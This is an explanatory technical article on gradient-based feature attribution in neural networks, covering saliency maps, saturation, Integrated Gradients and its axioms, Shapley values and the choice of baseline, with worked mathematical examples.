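# Gradient-based feature attribution in neural networks: Integrated Gradients, its variants and the problem of redundant features

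## What an attribution is, and what a gradient can tell

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input, or feature, for its contribution to that prediction. Features may be the pixels of a photograph, the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text or the columns of a table. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from the derivatives of a neural network, which standard software obtains with the same machinery that trains the network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) introduced Integrated Gradients, the best known of these methods. The methods need little computation and run on almost any network, but they often give high scores to redundant features, which carry the same evidence as others and add nothing once those are present.

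Developers use attribution scores to debug a model and to check whether it relies on the wrong features. Khakzar and co-workers, for example, rebuilt a pneumonia classifier that matched radiologists in accuracy, and found that in many cases the image features behind its output did not correspond to the disease (Khakzar, 2023, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*). Such features may come from the scanner or from the way a hospital stores its images, and a classifier that depends on them can fail on another hospital's patients. Developers can also show the scores to people affected by a model's decision. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, so that the doctor can allow for the model's weaknesses.

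### From a network to a list of scores

Once training has fixed its weights, a classifier is just a function. It takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xn) and returns one number for each class, S1(x), S2(x) and so on. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Two classes with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. So do two classes with logits 12 and 10, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

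An attribution explains a single number, and the choice between logit and probability matters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits both for its attribution maps and for a related technique, synthesising an image that maximises a class score. For the synthesis, it justifies the choice on the ground that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Logits, however, are partly arbitrary. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily while leaving the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. For example, adding 5·x3 to every logit raises the gradient for x3 by 5 in every class without changing any prediction.

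Probabilities are immune to that trick, but they have a difficulty of their own. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∂S_c/∂x_i − ∂S_k/∂x_i)

so the gradient of the probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients, and the weights add up to P_c(1 − P_c). At a probability of 0.99 that is about 0.01. The more confident the network, the fainter the gradient. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) comes down on the side of probabilities; *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the matter as still under debate. Practice remains split: the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients defines the output as a number between 0 and 1, while a recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, takes the logit. Anyone comparing two published maps should check this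 first.

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution of a chosen output f(x) as a list of scores (a1, ..., an), one per feature, relative to a second input x′, the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of the features. For a photograph it is often a black image, for which the classifier's output is close to zero. They require a baseline because people assign blame by comparing an outcome with the case in which the supposed cause is absent. Arranged in the shape of the input, the scores form an attribution map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the map's usual colours, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

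Such a map should be faithful and stable. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model does, regardless of how sensible they look to a person. A map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks sensible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier's output depends on the grass. Stability is how little the scores change under small changes to the input, the method's settings or the training run. Two photographs that differ only by invisible noise and get the same prediction should normally get much the same map.

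### The gradient as local sensitivity

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates. Gradients were used as explanations before the deep-learning boom. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines the "explanation vector" of a data point as the gradient of the class probability at that point.

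Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear score, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image x0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at x0. One backward pass computes all of these weights. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The result is the plain gradient map, also known as a saliency map.

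Gradient maps proved useful for locating objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" took the brightest 5 per cent of each map as a seed, used colour segmentation to grow the seed into an object, and drew a box around it. The top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but the network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions. This is evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. It doesn't establish that those pixels produced the score. The paper added the segmentation step because a map might catch only the most distinctive part of an object.

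Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes input-times-gradient, which keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The paper interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how far the output would drop if x_i went to zero. With a nonzero baseline x′, the multiplier becomes x_i − x′_i.

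Ancona and colleagues have a good small example of the difference. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts invested. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. Input-times-gradient gives 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 for the first and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 for the second, which add up to the predicted $115,000. (The paper misprints the second product as $1,000, but its total is correct.) The two measures rank the investments in opposite order, since the second has almost ten times the gradient of the first but contributes less than a tenth as much to the result.

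Both lists are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning what would change the output now, so it is the right guide to where the next dollar should go. Input-times-gradient, in this linear model, measures contribution, meaning what produced the output relative to a reference. Contributions therefore depend on the reference. If the person would have had $95,000 in the first investment anyway, a baseline of (95,000, 0) leaves contributions of 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250 and $10,000, and the second investment again ranks first. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score "local" and "global" attribution, but elsewhere in the field "global" means "over the whole dataset", so "sensitivity" and "contribution" are less ambiguous.

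Someone whose insurance premium comes from a model of credit records could reasonably want to know which entries raised the premium, which is contribution, or which small change would lower it fastest, which is sensitivity. An attacker looking for the smallest alteration that will flip a classifier also wants sensitivity. Problems arise when a reader mistakes one for the other. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, correctly defines a large-gradient pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction, but then describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at", which does not follow from the definition. Khakzar reports that the gradient failed to reveal the contributing features in repeated experiments with different evaluation methods, and worries that a clinician who sees a pleasing map will conclude that the network used the highlighted tissue.

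### Saturation

In a linear model one multiplication converts sensitivity into contribution. In a network it may not, and a function of a single variable is enough to see why. The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common nonlinear element in neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with the baseline x′ = 0 and the input x = 2. At the baseline, ReLU(1) = 1, so f = 0. As x grows, f rises with slope 1 until both reach 1. Beyond that point the argument of the ReLU is negative, so f stays at 1. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and x = 2, and only x could have caused the rise. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is input-times-gradient, since 2 × 0 = 0.

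This flattening is called saturation. Even partial saturation can make the gradient at the input a poor guide to how much the function has changed along the way. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth curve 1 − exp(−5x), which climbs from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. The gradient can also overstate the change. The function ReLU(x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. At x = 1.5 it has risen by 0.5 from its value at zero, but input-times-gradient gives a contribution of 1.5, three times the actual change.

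Real networks saturate too, or at least the image classifier that Sundararajan and colleagues examined in 2016 did. It was a 22-layer GoogLeNet-type network that sorted pictures into 1,000 classes. They scaled the brightness of thirty random images from zero up to its true value and recorded the probability of the top class along the way. Every curve flattened, for most images by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers flattened as well, so the softmax, which squeezes outputs into the range from 0 to 1, does not fully explain the effect. They guessed that gradients go flat only after the network has learned a feature thoroughly, which would make saturation more typical of good classifiers than of bad ones.

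One of their pictures shows how this affects a heat map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas and ran the picture again, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the gradients still fell mostly outside the camera. This test proves little by itself, because it uses a single image and the network was not trained on photographs with black patches. However, they saw the same failure to highlight the relevant pixels in other images, and the mechanism is easy to understand. All gradients are tiny on the plateau, but a heat map displays only their relative sizes, so the largest of them still appear bright.

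The argument holds even though the 2016 classifier is long obsolete, because saturation depends on the function's shape around the input. Sarpong and Commey still count every purely local method as vulnerable to it.

One alternative to taking derivatives is to alter the input. Occlusion methods set a feature or a patch to zero, or cover it in grey, and measure how much the output changes. This measures contribution directly, but it requires one run of the network per feature, and the more elaborate versions that Ancona and colleagues cite can take hours for a single image. The map also changes with the size of the patch. Occlusion can also fail under saturation. In a small network from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), either of two inputs, both equal to 1, is enough to bring the output to its maximum, so removing one alone changes nothing and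 both score zero. Other methods keep the backward pass and modify its rules. Guided Backpropagation, as the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains, blocks the backward signal at a ReLU when the signal is negative, as well as when the ReLU was off. This makes the map cleaner but does not solve the problem of flat regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers, in proportion to each unit's weighted input. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of it reduces to input-times-gradient when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. DeepLIFT compares every unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, and replaces the slope at each nonlinearity with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the example above, the argument of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0,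 a ratio of 0.5, and 0.5 times the change of 2 in x gives the correct contribution of 1. However, two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores if their internal structure differs. Integrated Gradients obtains the same 0.5 by averaging ordinary gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, where the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second.

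## Integrated Gradients: the formula, the axioms and the computation

The line along which Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient consists of the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, they are copies of the picture at every brightness from zero to full. The score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

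The integral is the average partial derivative with respect to x_i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in x_i from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore scores zero.

The scores always add up to the change in the output. To see why, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point of the line. The chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

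By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores, so Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and it lets users add up scores over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did so for a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 per cent of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3 per cent.

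IG can be computed by hand for the function f(x1, x2) = x1²·x2, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 between these points. The partial derivatives are 2·x1·x2 and x1². On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, so the derivatives become 2α² and α². Their integrals over α from 0 to 1 are the IG scores, 2/3 and 1/3. Input-times-gradient would give 2 and 1, which add up to three times the actual change in output.

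### Computing the integral

For a deep network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1..m} ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each point costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. For x1²·x2 the sum converges like this:

| Steps (m) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum | Completeness gap |
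|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0000 | 1.0000 | 3.0000 | 200% |
| 5 | 0.8800 | 0.4400 | 1.3200 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.7175 | 0.3588 | 1.0763 | 7.6% |
| 50 | 0.6868 | 0.3434 | 1.0302 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.6700 | 0.3350 | 1.0050 | 0.5% |
| Exact | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 1.0000 | 0 |

With one step, the only point evaluated is the input itself, so the formula reduces to input-times-gradient. Every estimate is too high because each step uses the gradient at its far end, and here the gradient grows along the line. Using the gradient at the middle of each step is much more accurate, with five steps giving 0.66 and 0.33.

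The last column is used to check the error. The scores should add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so a user can run the network on both and see how far the computed sum is from the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of that total, and they advise developers to check it and add steps if the gap is too large. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

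A large gap proves that the scores are inaccurate, but they can also be inaccurate when the gap is small, because errors in single features can cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the path integral, but that is the error in the total. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. In an extreme case, f = x1² − x2² at (1, 1) from (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and −1, but a single step gives 2 and −2. Both are wrong by 100 per cent, yet the gap is zero.

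Swain and Singhi also measured the gap for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. With evenly spaced steps, the average relative gap was 0.708 at 16 steps, 0.374 at 32, 0.166 at 64 and 0.066 at 128. Even at 128 steps, it still exceeded the 5 per cent threshold, and step counts at the lower end of the range from 2017 would have been far too low for this network.

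Much of the wasted computation comes from saturation. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) found that the class probability for one image had already reached 0.83 at a quarter of full brightness, compared with 0.89 at the end of the line. Three-quarters of the evenly spaced steps therefore fall where the probability barely changes. They split the line into a few intervals, measured the change in probability over each, and allocated steps in proportion to the square root of that change, because direct proportionality left too few steps for intervals with small changes. With this method, InceptionV3 reached the same completeness gap 2.6 to 3.6 times faster, with the larger speedup at the stricter tolerance. Swain and Singhi instead choose the points once per network, using 200 sample images. Their method, RiemannOpt,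 cut the gap from 0.708 to 0.404 at 16 steps, but only from 0.066 to 0.065 at 128 steps.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes a variant of IG that concentrates on the part of the path where the model makes its decision. It reports that adaptive steps help this variant but make little difference to ordinary IG. That agrees with Swain and Singhi's result at 128 steps but not with Bhat and Raychowdhury's, and none of the three papers resolves the conflict. Better placement of the steps saves time but does not change what IG computes, so a user who has time for more steps loses nothing by spacing them evenly. IG can be computed exactly for networks made only of piecewise linear operations, but according to Swain and Singhi this takes about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models, and it does not work for networks with attention or layer normalisation.

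### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties, or axioms, that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that had them all. They justified IG this way, rather than by its results in experiments, because no experiment they could think of would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, or from the side effects of feeding the network altered images.

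Sensitivity(a) concerns a baseline and an input that differ in one feature only. If the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails whenever the function has gone flat at the input. Guided Backpropagation fails on the small network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Changing x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But Guided Backpropagation gives x2 a score of zero because it blocks the negative signal travelling back to x2.

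Implementation Invariance requires equal scores for any two networks that return the same output for every input. The network g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) computes the same function as f but subtracts 1 in a different place. The output of both networks rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT multiplies the ratios of output change to input change through the layers. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. The difference matters because training can produce either set of weights, depending on the initial weights.

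Completeness fails for the gradient and for input-times-gradient, as the example of x1²·x2 showed. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger form of Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature has changed, it must receive the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this implication holds for IG, which gives nothing to unchanged features, but not for attribution methods in general. For example, a rule that always assigned the entire change to the first feature would satisfy completeness but give zero to the second feature even when only the second had changed.

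Sensitivity(b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Splitting the change in output equally among all features would violate this axiom.

Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. This is a natural requirement for a system that averages the outputs of several networks. Maps that use the absolute value of the gradient violate it. For example, the feature x1 gets a score of 1 for both the function x1 and the function −x1, so linearity requires a score of 2 for their sum, but the sum is zero everywhere and the score is 0.

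Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. A method that switches features on one at a time and credits each with the resulting change violates this axiom. For x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), switching on x1 first changes nothing, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. IG satisfies symmetry and gives each 1/2. For the same reason, it gives equal credit to redundant copies of a feature.

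### Path methods and the claim of uniqueness

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. A path method takes any route γ(t) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and scores feature i by

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

By the same chain-rule argument, path methods satisfy completeness. They also satisfy Linearity, Sensitivity(b) and Implementation Invariance, but they differ in how they divide the total among the features. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with f = x1·x2 and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x1 is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of x2 is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so both features get the same score, while a path that bends below the line gives x2 the larger score.

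The claim that IG is special among all these methods comes from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system, and f(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x = (x1, ..., xn). A cost-sharing rule divides this cost among the towns. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley proposed a rule that is IG with zero demand as the baseline. In 2004 Friedman considered cost functions that have continuous derivatives, are zero at zero demand and never fall as demand grows, and required that no town receive a negative share. He proved that, under these conditions, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no demand decreases along the path.

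Sundararajan and colleagues carried this over to neural networks with two claims, both of which turned out to be wrong as stated. The first, for which they cited Friedman, was that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity(b), Linearity and Completeness. The second, for which they offered a proof, was that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

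Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem can't be carried over directly to neural networks, because a network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed. Allowing them lets in paths that Friedman's conditions exclude. Take f = x1·x2 with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), and follow the path (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0). On the first leg, x1 is 0, so both scores stay at 0. On the second, x1 rises from 0 to 1 while x2 is 1, which gives x1 a score of 1. On the third, x2 falls from 1 to 0 while x1 is 1, which gives x2 a score of −1. The resulting attribution, (1, −1), satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here, because x2 has the same value at both ends and the function never falls when a feature grows. Lundstrom and colleagues found that two other uniqueness proofs, both from 2020,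 had used results from the cost-sharing literature in the same way and failed for the same reason.

Their repair is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This suffices because a function with continuous derivatives on a bounded region has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear part to be subtracted again. With the new axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, monotone or not.

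Lerma and Lucas had already found a gap in the other step. Symmetry constrains a method only when the two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In every other case the path is free to bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact example on the unit square:

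γ_i(t) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) · t^((x_i − x′_i)²)

For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both exponents are 1 and the path is straight. For the input (1, 0.5), the second exponent is 0.25, so x2 rises faster than x1 at first. With f = x1·x2, this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives 0.25 and 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry as the 2017 paper defines it. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without some justification. Researchers have also proposed bent paths for practical reasons, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that such a path preserves symmetry as long as the symmetric features stay equal throughout.

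Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then set out four lists of properties, each of which singles out IG:

| Methods under comparison | Properties that only IG satisfies together |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry; affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; Linearity; affine scale invariance; non-decreasing positivity; proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; Linearity; Sensitivity(b); symmetric monotonicity |
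| All methods with a baseline, on analytic functions only | A fixed rule for dividing credit on products of powers; continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires that the scores stay the same when a feature's units change, for example when a model that takes a temperature in Fahrenheit is adapted to Celsius. The path must therefore have the same shape for all inputs, apart from being stretched to fit. Since symmetry requires a straight line from (0, ..., 0) to (1, ..., 1), the path must be straight for all inputs, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found.

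Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, as when investors in a common fund share the return according to what they paid in. Under symmetric monotonicity, if the slope of one function in feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of another function in feature j, then i's score per unit of change for the first function must not be greater than j's for the second. For networks with ReLUs, this third result needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of monotonicity based on small finite differences. The last list covers only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, so it excludes ReLU networks.

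These theorems are sound, unlike the 2017 argument, but they are only as convincing as the added properties they assume. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. The rule for products of powers states the attributions that IG gives for those functions, so a reader who doubts IG has little reason to accept it as a premise.

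*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a different case for the straight line, based on attributions between a network's hidden layers, where the choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary. If the axes are rotated until the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit, because the others are inactive. Only the straight line gives this result for every rotation. The proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem in the form that Lundstrom and colleagues refuted, so it needs their additional axiom or something like it. The argument is also less persuasive for ordinary inputs such as the columns of a credit record, because these have fixed meanings and nobody needs scores for a rotated mixture of age and income.

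### Shapley values and the min example

Among methods that average over monotone paths, the main alternative to Integrated Gradients is the Shapley value, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Shapley-Shubik after the cost-sharing literature. It starts at the baseline, switches features to their input values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the model's output. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. Each order is a path along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input, so for n features the Shapley value averages n! path methods. It satisfies all the axioms in the 2017 paper, including symmetry.

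IG and the Shapley value can still disagree. For example, let f = min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, the features are α and 3α, so x1 is always the smaller. The slope is therefore 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, and IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values. If x1 changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x2 changes and raises it to 1, so the increase is attributed to x2. In the other order, it is attributed to x1. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

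If x1 is the number of bicycle frames in a workshop and x2 the number of pairs of wheels, one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle. IG gives all the credit to the frame, because frames limit production at every stage as the two stocks grow together. The Shapley value credits both equally, because the workshop can build nothing if either is missing. Both attributions are correct answers to different, reasonable questions. IG's score of zero for the wheels does not violate Sensitivity(a), because that axiom applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature, and here both stocks differ. If the baseline were (1, 0), with the frame already in the workshop, IG would give the wheels the full score of 1.

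Products of powers produce the same kind of disagreement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with both features raised from 0 to 2. The Shapley value splits the output of 2¹⁰¹ evenly, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x1, in proportion to the exponents. They find the even split naive, though it is defensible for someone who cares whether features are present or absent, since setting either one back to zero would wipe out the whole output. Proportionality is a clearer argument for IG with (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3). IG divides the total of 64 in proportion to the inputs, 16 to 48, while the Shapley value divides it 19 to 45.

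Both methods satisfy the 2017 axioms, so those axioms give no reason to prefer either one. The properties that distinguish them reflect what the user wants the scores to mean. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference in the min example "somewhat subjective", and Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely because economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. One commenter on the Apollo Research post rejected even completeness, arguing that no sensible method can satisfy it. The reply was that scores without a fixed total are hardly attributions.

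Lower computation time is a firmer reason to choose IG for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them on one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The intermediate images, part photograph and part black, may also be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this would distort the scores, but they did not test it.

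### ReLU, max and missing derivatives

The proof of completeness assumed that f has a derivative everywhere on the line. Networks with ReLUs or max pooling (layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values) have kinks where the derivative does not exist. Completeness still holds if the path crosses these kinks only at isolated points, because single points add nothing to an integral.

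The 2017 paper required only that the function be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would attribute none of the rise to the input. Their corrected theorem requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Common networks meet this condition on any bounded range of inputs. The theorem also requires derivatives at almost every point of the path itself, which can fail even for simple networks.

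For max(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), IG is undefined because the whole path lies on the line x1 = x2, where neither partial derivative exists. Near that input, IG gives all the credit to x1 at (1.001, 1) and all of it to x2 at (1, 1.001). Lundstrom and colleagues show more generally that IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input when the network contains ReLU or max functions. They also prove a limit on how fast the scores can change when the gradient itself is Lipschitz continuous.

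Software still returns scores at (1, 1), but they can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. The maximum can be written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 or as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Libraries commonly set the slope of a ReLU to 0 when its input is exactly 0, which gives the full score of 1 to x2 in the first version and to x1 in the second. The scores computed on this line therefore break both Symmetry and Implementation Invariance, which the exact formula satisfies wherever it applies.

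Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve removes the ambiguity. The softplus function ln(1 + exp(βz))/β approaches ReLU(z) as β grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the IG scores of the smoothed network approach those of the original if almost all of the path avoids the kinks. Their theorem doesn't cover the diagonal, but softplus has a slope of 1/2 at zero for every β, so both ways of writing the maximum give each input a score of 1/2 there.

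Such ties can happen in real images. Across a patch of uniform colour, neighbouring activations in a convolutional network are equal. With a black baseline, they stay equal as the brightness changes along the path, so the inputs to a max-pooling layer over that patch are always tied.

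## Choosing the baseline and the path

With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so IG gives these pixels a score of zero even if the network depends on them being dark. This is a problem for a picture of a black cat, or a scan in which a shadow indicates disease.

Consider a detector for a bright pixel next to a dark one, f(x1, x2) = x1·(1 − x2), where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the input (1, 0) the output is 1, and inverting either pixel would bring it down to 0. IG divides the credit differently for each baseline:

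| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 (white) | Score of x2 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average over black and white | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over all four black-and-white pairs | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All five rows are correct. They compare the same input with different references, and each single-colour baseline is blind to its own colour.

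### What each baseline counts as absence

A black baseline image represents the absence of light. The mean of the data, another common baseline, represents the absence of anything unusual. It suits tabular data better than zero does, because an income of zero is highly informative about a loan applicant, but an applicant with exactly the average income gets a score of zero for income. A blurred copy of the image represents the absence of detail. Blurring hardly changes large flat areas, so a clear sky scores close to zero whether or not the network uses it. Sarpong and Commey also list baselines for particular kinds of data, such as a paraphrase for a sentence.

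Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, avoids a single reference by averaging IG over baselines drawn at random from the data:

EG_i(x) = E[IG_i(x; x′)]

When baselines are sampled from the data, the scores for each baseline x′ sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the averaged scores sum to f(x) minus the mean output over the data. A feature now counts as absent when it takes its value from another example. A black pixel therefore gets a nonzero score whenever the sampled images are brighter at that spot and the network responds to the difference. The drawbacks are the extra computation and the intermediate images, which are blends of two photographs.

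Different baselines have done best on different data. *Guided Integrated Gradients* compares three baselines by how well high attribution scores coincide with objects that people had outlined. It measures this by AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the outline scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so random scores would give 0.5. For ordinary IG on ImageNet photographs, a black baseline gave 0.655, an average over black and white 0.667, and an average over two random baselines 0.689. On 165 retina photographs the order was reversed, with 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791. Overlap with an outline is weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network, because a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, reached 0.610 on the same ImageNet task and scored higher than IG with a black baseline on another photograph collection, Open Images, by 0.606 to 0.557.

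Murphy and Shrestha (2026) compared Expected Gradients with plain IG on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, and their results show no clear advantage for Expected Gradients. Across two networks and four measures, it scored below IG in six of the eight comparisons, often by less than the margin of error. On three tabular datasets, its attribution scores changed two to six times as much as IG's when the input changed slightly. Some of this difference could be sampling noise, if the software drew new baselines for each run.

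### How the straight line collects unwanted credit

The sum of the IG scores depends only on the two ends of the path, but its division among features depends on every point in between. Each small step adds g_i·Δx_i to the score of feature i, where g_i is the gradient with respect to that feature at that point. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 0.01 where the gradient is (101, −99). The output rises by only 0.02, but the pixels' scores change by 1.01 and −0.99. Nearly all of this gradient is perpendicular to the path, and that part changes the individual scores without affecting their sum.

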